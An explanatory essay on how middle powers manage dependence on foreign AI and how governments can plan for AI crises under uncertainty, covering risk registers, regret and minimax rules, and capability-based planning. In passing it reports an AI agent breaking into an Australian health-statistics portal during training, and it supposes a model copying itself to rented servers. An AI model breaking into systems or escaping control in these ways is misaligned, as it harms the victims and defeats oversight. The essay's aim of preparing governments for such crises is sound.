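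Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister said operators should comply with the US rule tightening AI chip exports, although he didn't know how it would affect their financing, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials carry out checks. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there. Wong thought the country could manage losing the trade in chips used elsewhere and was more concerned about the chips that local companies use. Singapore's digital ministry said on 18 November that the two governments would work on arrangements for "continued trusted access".

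Singapore's policy is not to enforce other countries' export controls. But Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that American officials will consider how effective each country's own controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. A government that wants more licences therefore has a strong reason to help enforce American controls that it had no part in writing.

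### Other countries' accidents and wars

A foreign model can harm a country that refuses to buy it. Australia had no authority over the training run in which an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal. Its Home Affairs department had warned 104 agencies on 27 May, about three weeks before the breach, that AI was shortening the time available to fix vulnerabilities, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026).

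The Australian government now wants AI companies to report such incidents to the victim and to Australia's cyber intelligence agency. The government has some leverage over a company with Australian customers, but much less over one that does no business in Australia.

A country that hosts another country's data centres can also lose computing capacity in a war over which it has little influence. In the conflict between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served clients from many countries. Tech Policy Press calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

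### Is strategic autonomy still possible?

Strategic autonomy means depending less on other countries in order to act more freely. Ahmed and Chorev (2026) argue in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI will frustrate governments that pursue this autonomy. Their RAND essay describes the layers of capability a country needs to turn AI into national power.

No emerging power has the full combination of chips, compute, capital, talent and energy needed for frontier models, as Chorev explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*. Canada, for example, has about 10 percent of the world's top AI researchers but attracts less than 2 percent of AI venture capital, by Rohozinski's figures. Ahmed and Chorev therefore think the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow.

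They think the leading powers, the United States and China, will be disappointed too, because both will still need other countries' resources and markets. That need gives smaller states whatever bargaining power they have.

The best argument against RAND's view is that a country can act freely without producing everything itself. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) disputes the common assumption that a state controls AI only to the extent that it builds and owns the technology. By that standard, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China have control over AI.

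For most uses in factories, hospitals and shipping, a model close to the frontier is good enough, according to Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026). If China's best models are six to nine months behind America's and developers keep publishing them, a country that lost American services would fall back by months rather than have to start from nothing.

How much those months matter depends on the task. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months, a model eight months behind could handle tasks about 40 percent as long as those the best model can handle. A hospital that uses AI to summarise notes might not notice the difference, but a bank defending itself against an attacker with the best model might.

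Leicht thinks cases like the bank's will become common, because small differences in capability could decide whether a company keeps its customers or whether a regulator keeps up with the firms it oversees. But many attackers will also use models slightly behind the frontier, which reduces the disadvantage for defenders who do the same.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ahmed and Chorev want countries to manage dependence by building national capacity and cooperating, and their critics don't expect any country to make everything at home. Brookings (2026) similarly concludes that no country can separate itself entirely from AI's global foundations. The two sides still disagree about whether a lag of several months will stay tolerable as AI improves, and whether anyone will keep publishing models so close to the frontier.

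The Tony Blair Institute is more optimistic, arguing that countries that deploy AI widely and negotiate well will renew their sovereignty. Wide use should bring large benefits, but it also makes losing access more damaging. NATO already processes up to 300 billion tokens (small units of text) a month with OpenAI's models and would struggle to move that work elsewhere in a week.

### American, Chinese or domestic models

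A government without a frontier developer has three main sources of models:

| Source | Main attraction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| American services | The most capable models, with no need to own the chips | The company or the US government can withdraw them |
| Chinese open-weight models | Free to download and adapt | Developers may stop publishing, and flaws can be hard to find |
| Domestic models, such as those of France's Mistral | The developer answers to the country's own laws | They are usually weaker, and still need imported chips |

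Published models have an advantage for a country worried about losing access, because nobody can recall them. Users can also adapt such models to needs that large companies neglect. Researchers in Montreal, for example, trained a version of the Chinese model Qwen on 20 African languages.

A downloaded model soon falls behind if no new version follows. Leicht warns that China might stop publishing its best models once other countries rely on them. Running a model for a whole economy also takes a lot of chips, so a Malaysian data centre using a Chinese model could still need an American licence for the chips.

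Rohozinski adds that a government gives away part of its judgment if it uses an American model to assess its exposure to American sanctions. The same would apply to a Chinese model and Chinese supply chains. He concludes that allies of the United States need their own models.

European banks seem interested in that option. Mistral was in talks to supply them with a cybersecurity model similar to Mythos, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. The talks show demand for a European alternative, but they don't show that Mistral can match Mythos.

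Some countries combine several ways of managing their dependence on foreign AI. Japan relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies but also funds Japanese-language models for government services. Chatham House calls this hedging and warns that it takes a lot of technical skill and can make every supplier suspicious.

### Three ways to become less dependent

| Strategy | What it costs | What would make it fail |
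|---|---|---|
| Build a national model | Spending that rises as frontier models become more expensive | The model falls too far behind, or is no better than a free one |
| Specialize in an input or in testing | Years of concentrated investment, or scarce experts | Buyers find a substitute, a foreign company buys the business, or developers refuse access |
| Pool resources | Slow negotiations and some loss of national control | Members make separate deals or can't agree who benefits |

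**Building a national model** gets harder each year that frontier spending grows. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to develop, that cost triples every year, and a follower can copy the main advances for a tenth of what the leader spends. The follower would pay $100 million now and $900 million in two years, while most of the revenue would go to the leaders. Canada's 2024 budget set aside $2 billion for computing capacity over five years, or $400 million a year. That annual amount is less than a tenth of one percent of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

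Leicht worries most that a national project can fail slowly. Ministers can point to the project whenever someone asks what the government is doing about AI, and admitting failure gets more embarrassing as the spending grows. Ministers may also push companies and civil servants to use the domestic product even when it is worse.

A national model can still be useful as insurance. Suppose a country gains $10 billion a year from AI and faces a 5 percent chance each year of a twelve-month cutoff. If a national model would preserve $7 billion of the gain, it is worth 5 percent of that, or $350 million a year. But if the country could preserve $6 billion with a free open-weight model, the national model preserves only $1 billion more, which is worth $50 million a year. A government that distrusts Chinese models, or expects the supply of new ones to end, would place a higher value on a national model.

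Some national models have more modest aims. In September 2025, Switzerland released Apertus, a fully open model trained on the national supercomputer with text in more than 1,000 languages. Such a project can serve neglected languages and train local experts without matching the most advanced models.

**Specializing** means supplying something that the leading countries need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. This gives the Netherlands leverage that few larger countries have, although ASML would lose sales if the Dutch government carried out a threat to withhold the machines.

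Few countries can create another ASML on purpose, because nobody knows which inputs will be scarce in ten years. Chatham House thinks energy could be the main bottleneck by 2030, which would help the Gulf states, Canada and the Nordic countries. A country can also lose a strength after developing it. Google bought the British company DeepMind for more than $500 million in 2014, and many in Britain welcomed the sale as a vote of confidence. Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss and recommends that governments have the power to block such purchases.

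Testing is a cheaper speciality. AISI costs about £66 million a year, and its expertise probably helped Britain to test Mythos while most of Europe was still asking for information. But testers need permission from the developer, and often from the developer's government. Britain's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 suggests that being useful doesn't guarantee access. Testing also gives a country less bargaining power than making a scarce machine it can refuse to sell, because an institute that refuses to test a model mostly harms itself.

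**Pooling resources** spreads the cost among countries and makes it harder for a great power to isolate one of them. The EU has gone furthest, with shared supercomputers, joint research programmes and the AI Act. Chatham House doesn't expect the bloc to become a leader in frontier AI, and its members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies.

Acting as a bloc didn't get the EU quick access to Mythos. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited more than three months for access after Anthropic first offered it, partly because of the American ban. Three Japanese banks reportedly got access after Japan's prime minister met the US Treasury secretary. One comparison proves little, but it shows why each country is tempted to make its own deal, which would weaken the bloc.

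A coalition may do better if it shares only the capabilities that require scale. Brookings suggests that middle powers pool these, keep control of how they use AI at home, and promise to buy from one another. It sees the best opportunity in AI for industry and infrastructure, where American platforms are less entrenched, though China is already strong in robotics.

A shared fallback model would fit this approach. In the insurance example, the model is worth $50 million a year to one country, so it would be worth $500 million a year to ten countries in the same position that shared it. They would have to agree in advance how to divide the computing power, because in a cutoff they would all need it at once.

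## How can a government compare these risks without reliable probabilities?

The estimate that a national AI model was worth $350 million a year as insurance assumed that the country had a 5 percent chance each year of losing access to foreign AI. Nobody knows the real probability of that loss, of a rogue system escaping, or of a rival gaining a lasting lead. Governments have to decide what to fund under deep uncertainty, which means that experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on which outcomes are possible.

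### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Governments usually estimate how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do, then prepare most for those that score high on both. In Britain, the department responsible for a risk describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and scores it. The scores go into the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified, and into a public version called the National Risk Register. The July 2026 edition has 95 entries, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Likelihood scores run from 1, for a chance below 0.2 percent, to 5, for a chance above 25 percent. Impact scores also run from 1 to 5.

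Ranking risks requires departments to describe them in the same terms, which helps ministers who can't fund everything. It works well for dangers like floods, which have long records, but much less well for dangers with no record. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found that many likelihood estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. An estimate of 0.6 to 6 percent, for example, covers three of the five likelihood bands, so the risk could belong near the bottom of the ranking or near the top.

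Impact scores can also hide large differences in severity. Hilton, who studied extreme risks at Cambridge, told the Lords inquiry in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the top score covered everything that killed more than 1,000 people. An accident with 1,500 deaths and a pandemic with 150,000 would both have scored 5. Hilton also noted that officials had chosen the worst case for influenza partly by asking what the health service could reasonably plan for. The scenario therefore reflected what planners could cope with as well as what might happen.

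Three features of the British system make it especially hard to fit AI in:

- **The time horizon.** According to Hilton, the government cut the period it looked ahead from five years to two in 2019. Sir Patrick Vallance, then its chief scientific adviser, told the Lords that with a two-year outlook "you get the wrong answer". The government now looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but still only two for malicious acts, because it thinks those threats change faster. Two years is very little time to recruit specialists and get money for them.
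- **The likelihood floor.** Hilton reported that the assessment left out anything with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Many forecasts of AI disaster are far above that. But if one expert puts a danger at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, officials have to pick an expert before they can apply the floor.
- **The category.** The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Hansard. The guide to the July edition keeps that classification, although it does consider how AI could make cyberattacks worse.

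### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Officials can rank a danger correctly and still badly underestimate its harm, as Britain's did before COVID-19. They had treated pandemic influenza as a top-priority risk since 2010. The 2017 risk register gave influenza and new infectious diseases the same likelihood score, 4 out of 5, but estimated 20,000 to 750,000 deaths from influenza and only up to 100 from a new disease. By 18 November 2021, Britain had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19, more than 1,600 times the upper estimate for a new disease.

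The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's statement* (2024) says that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The plan dated from 2011, and Hilton found no discussion of lockdowns in it. According to NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospitals, the inquiry criticised the risk assessment because officials had relied too much on a single influenza scenario and had planned to deal with the effects of a disease instead of stopping its spread. They had never rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns, as City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* reports, and they abandoned most of the plan as soon as they needed it.

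Officials were right to put a pandemic near the top of the list, but they mistakenly prepared for only one version of it. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of civil contingencies, told the Lords that there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would take the form of influenza. After the incidents of 2026, governments would make a similar mistake if they built every AI emergency plan around an agent that breaks into computers and belongs to a company willing to help.

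Imagining more scenarios would not have been enough either, because the government also had to act on what it learned. In 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and concluded that they needed clearer plans for quarantine, protective equipment and testing. A larger influenza exercise that year found that the country couldn't cope with a severe pandemic. The Lords committee concluded that the government had not acted on the influenza exercise's central lessons before COVID-19 arrived.

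Britain has since changed its pandemic planning, which now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The Cabinet Office is also reviewing how it assesses risks, so that departments consider several scenarios for each one, and expects to make changes from 2027. One idea the Lords heard was to assess risks by how bad an event would be and how well the country could respond, rather than by how likely it is. The UK government (2025) said it had started work on a pilot along these lines with the Royal Academy of Engineering.

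### One choice under three rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a government can do nothing, require licences for powerful models immediately, or build capacity first. Building capacity means hiring testers, collecting reports from companies and preparing emergency plans, while leaving heavier rules for later. AI might then progress slowly, progress fast in a way that companies and existing laws can manage, or progress fast and become dangerous. The losses, in arbitrary units, are:

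| | Slow | Fast but manageable | Fast and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Strict licensing now | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Capacity first | 5 | 15 | 45 |

Licensing does a lot of harm in the first two worlds because it delays useful products and adds little safety. The harm is greatest in the manageable world, where there are more useful products to delay.

Someone who trusts probabilities can compare expected losses. The expected loss of an option is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, all added together. If the three worlds have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected loss of building capacity first is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 45, or 12. The table gives the results for three sets of probabilities:

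| Slow, manageable, dangerous | No preparation | Strict licensing now | Capacity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 16 | 33 | **12** |
| 0.8, 0.19, 0.01 | **4.8** | 31.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 74 | **32** | 35 |

Each option has the lowest expected loss under one set of probabilities. A sceptic about advanced AI would do nothing, and someone who expects disaster would require licences. Calculating expected losses makes their disagreement clearer, but a minister can't use it to decide which of them to believe.

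A very cautious government could ignore probabilities and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. The largest losses are 100 for no preparation, 40 for licensing and 45 for capacity first, so that government would choose licensing. But the worst-case loss for licensing is only 5 units smaller than for capacity first, and its loss is 25 units larger in both of the worlds where AI isn't dangerous. Under this rule, those extra losses don't affect the choice, however likely those worlds are.

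Regret is a less extreme measure. The regret of an option is its loss minus the loss of the option that would have been best in that world. In the dangerous world licensing is best, with a loss of 30, so a government that did nothing and lost 100 has a regret of 70:

| | Slow | Fast but manageable | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| Strict licensing now | 30 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
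| Capacity first | 5 | 0 | 15 | **15** |

Capacity first has the smallest maximum regret. It's never far from the best choice, which is roughly what "low-regret" means.

This rule has an odd weakness because its result can depend on an option that nobody wants. Suppose an adviser adds a total ban on new models, with losses of 60, 60 and 5. The ban has a maximum regret of 60, so the rule would not select it. But adding it lowers the best possible loss in the dangerous world from 30 to 5, which raises the maximum regret of capacity first to 40. Licensing stays at 30, so the rule now selects it, even though the losses for licensing and capacity first have not changed. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result.

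The losses are guesses too. The figure of 45 for "capacity first" assumes that officials use the capacity they build. They may not. American tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models, and British officials did not put the main lessons of their influenza exercise into practice. If the government ignores its testers and loses 65 in the dangerous world, the maximum regret of "capacity first" rises to 35, and licensing has the lowest maximum regret, at 30.

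The figure for licensing is just as open to doubt, because compute thresholds can miss dangerous models. If a licensing system missed one and the loss was 80, capacity first would have both the smallest worst-case loss and the smallest maximum regret. In this comparison, whether each policy would work as intended matters as much as how dangerous AI turns out to be.

### Looking for the point where a plan fails

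Robust decision making uses the same kind of table differently. Analysts test a plan against many futures without first asking which is most likely. They look for the conditions in which the plan does badly, then change it or decide what to watch for.

In the example, they could keep the chance of the manageable world at 30 percent and vary the chance of the dangerous one. Capacity first has the smallest expected loss when that chance is between about 3 and 62 percent. An official who thinks the chance is 5 percent and one who thinks it is 50 percent can therefore support the same policy. If the government would ignore its testers, the range shrinks to between 5 and about 42 percent, and the more worried official would switch to licensing.

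A government can also use this analysis to improve the plan. If the main danger is that a future government will ignore the evidence, the legislature could pass a licensing law now with one of the automatic triggers that Winter and Bullock propose. Suppose this adds 3 units to the loss from capacity first in each of the two milder worlds, but reduces the loss in the dangerous world from 65 back to 45. The maximum regret is then 15 again.

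Governments already plan this way for some physical dangers. Hilton praised the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which British officials designed to adapt to different rates of sea-level rise. AI is harder to plan for because a company may not know what a model can do until after training it, whereas sea level rises slowly and anyone can measure it.

### Planning around capabilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI emergencies. They think it is easier to work out what a government would need to do in a crisis than to estimate how likely the crisis is. For example, officials could already say who would have to detect a frontier model that had copied itself to rented servers, and what legal powers they would need.

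The method has three steps:

1. Build a varied set of scenarios. The team used four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, and attacks that use AI for biological or cyber harm. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This guards against an error in American planning, where 12 of 15 national scenarios involved terrorism and skewed the list of things the country thought it needed.
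2. Rate each capability in each scenario. A capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or cutting off compute. Raters first decide whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. Then they score how effective it would be and how much harm using it would cause.
3. Apply a decision rule to the ratings. A government can apply several rules to the same ratings, so it doesn't have to settle its attitude to risk first.

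The paper proposes five rules:

| Rule | Capabilities it favours |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Those that help in many scenarios without severe side effects |
| Strict effectiveness | Those that change the outcome of a crisis |
| Misuse-averse | Those that cost the state money and effort but don't endanger other people |
| Minimax | Those that nothing else can replace |
| Worst-case insurance | Those that nothing else can replace in the most extreme scenarios |

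In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was strict effectiveness, because coordination is useful almost everywhere but rarely stops a crisis by itself. Mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed system.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rules keep agreeing in a larger study, a government could act before settling how cautious it wants to be. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules overlap by design. Four of the five count a capability only if it is at least partly effective, then add conditions about side effects or substitutes, so a capability that passes one is fairly likely to pass the others. The fifth rule requires greater effectiveness, and it produced a different ranking.

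The pilot also found that governments would struggle to improvise. All but one of the capabilities usually needed advance preparation. The gap between what a crisis would require and what a competent government could put together at short notice was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, compared with 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks. One likely reason for the difference is that countries already have health services and cybersecurity agencies, but no equivalent for an AI system that nobody controls.

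Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. A government that bought only the top six from a ranked list would have no chance of responding successfully to these scenarios. Even with all 12, if each has a 90 percent chance of working when needed and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them work is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. For these emergencies, it makes more sense to fund a complete response to one scenario than the highest-ranked parts of responses to several.

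The pilot is too small to guide a budget. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. They say they don't hold the results strongly, and that the main obstacle to a full study is finding enough expert time. With 28 scenarios, the complete table would have 1,820 cells, each needing up to five judgments.

Even a full study would leave out the price of building and maintaining a capability, which a finance ministry needs to know. The ratings cover the harm from using a capability, so a very expensive one could count as "no-regret" if it was safe and often useful. Because every scenario is a crisis, the method, like RAND's exercises, can show what a government would want in an emergency, but not how much the ministry should spend on emergencies instead of on schools or research. Leaving the scenarios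 unweighted also doesn't avoid probabilities entirely, because a set with eight cyber scenarios and two about jobs would favour cyber capabilities.

Britain could use the method in its National Capabilities Assessment, which checks how ready the government is for the worst cases in its planning assumptions. In 2026 it covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team was responsible for challenging the results. But officials derive those planning assumptions from the sudden emergencies in the national risk assessment, and AI is not among them. The capabilities assessment may therefore test whether Britain can restore telephone networks after an AI-assisted attack, but not whether anyone could shut down the AI. Mengesha and colleagues note that no department is responsible for working out what the country would need for AI. Naming a lead institution for each kind of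 crisis would cost very little.

### Twenty-three measures that should be hard to regret

A government can instead start with a list of policies and keep only those that would do little harm if the danger never came. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Progress, takes this approach. It responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the ability to pace automated AI research. The institute's team weren't sure that slowing research would do more good than harm, so they looked for preparations that would be useful either way. One reason they give for preparing is that a political backlash against AI could lead to crude policies such as broad bans on data centres.

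They summarise the results in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. To qualify, a measure should:

1. target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely
4. avoid putting more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
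5. avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse

The 23 recommendations cover transparency, state capacity, risk management, verification, resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. Unlike the capability ratings, the five criteria cover a measure's drawbacks if no crisis comes. But a measure can meet all five on paper and still have drawbacks that are easy to miss.

The first recommendation is for companies to voluntarily publish more about the science of AI progress and how far they have automated their research. This would help outsiders judge whether AI research is about to speed up. Fist and colleagues would let companies hold back sensitive breakthroughs. They think the commercial and security risks are manageable, because leading American and Chinese companies already know most of the general facts.

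As historical examples, they praise OpenAI for publishing details of how it trained GPT-3 in 2020, and Google for publishing research in 2022 on how a model's abilities depend on compute, data and design. But such research also helps other developers get more from the same chips, which would weaken any later limit on training compute. Voluntary disclosure can also conflict with the fourth criterion, since an open company gives information to competitors that keep theirs secret. Publishing how much research a company has automated is much safer than publishing how it did so.

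The team's second recommendation is that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents, and that it also require protection for whistleblowers. The team point to the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. The direct cost to a large company is small, but if officials lack the staff to understand the reports, the public may wrongly believe that someone is supervising the company.

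Passing reporting rules could also require political concessions. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June combined federal duties with a three-year freeze on state rules. Anyone who supported the reporting duties as a low-regret measure would also have had to accept the freeze, which is much easier to regret. A government should therefore judge the whole bill, not only the part that meets the criteria.

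Recommendation 23 is that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated research and on ways to verify agreements, according to the Institute for Progress. It does well in every world in the example. If AI progresses slowly, the countries lose some staff time, and if it becomes dangerous, they may be able to make an agreement that would otherwise have taken years to prepare. The main drawback is that the work takes time from the same few experts who test models. Some verification technology could also fail the fifth criterion, because a government could misuse chip tracking domestically.

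Staff time is a larger problem for the list as a whole. If 20 of the recommendations each needed five government specialists, they would take up 100 people, the entire staff that CNAS proposed for an enlarged CAISI. Each measure requires little on its own, but a government that tried to do all of them at once might do none of them well. It would have to rank them, and the criteria only determine which measures qualify.

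The criteria also can't show whether cheap measures are enough. In the invented example, doing nothing meets the third criterion because its loss in the slow world is zero. Strict licensing fails it with a loss of 30, even when there is good evidence that AI will be dangerous. For an expensive measure, ministers can instead ask how likely the danger would have to be to justify the cost. Licensing has a smaller expected loss than capacity first only if the chance of the dangerous world is above 62.5 percent, or above about 42 percent if the government would ignore its testers. Officials who cannot agree on an exact probability may still be able to agree on whether it is above or below the threshold.
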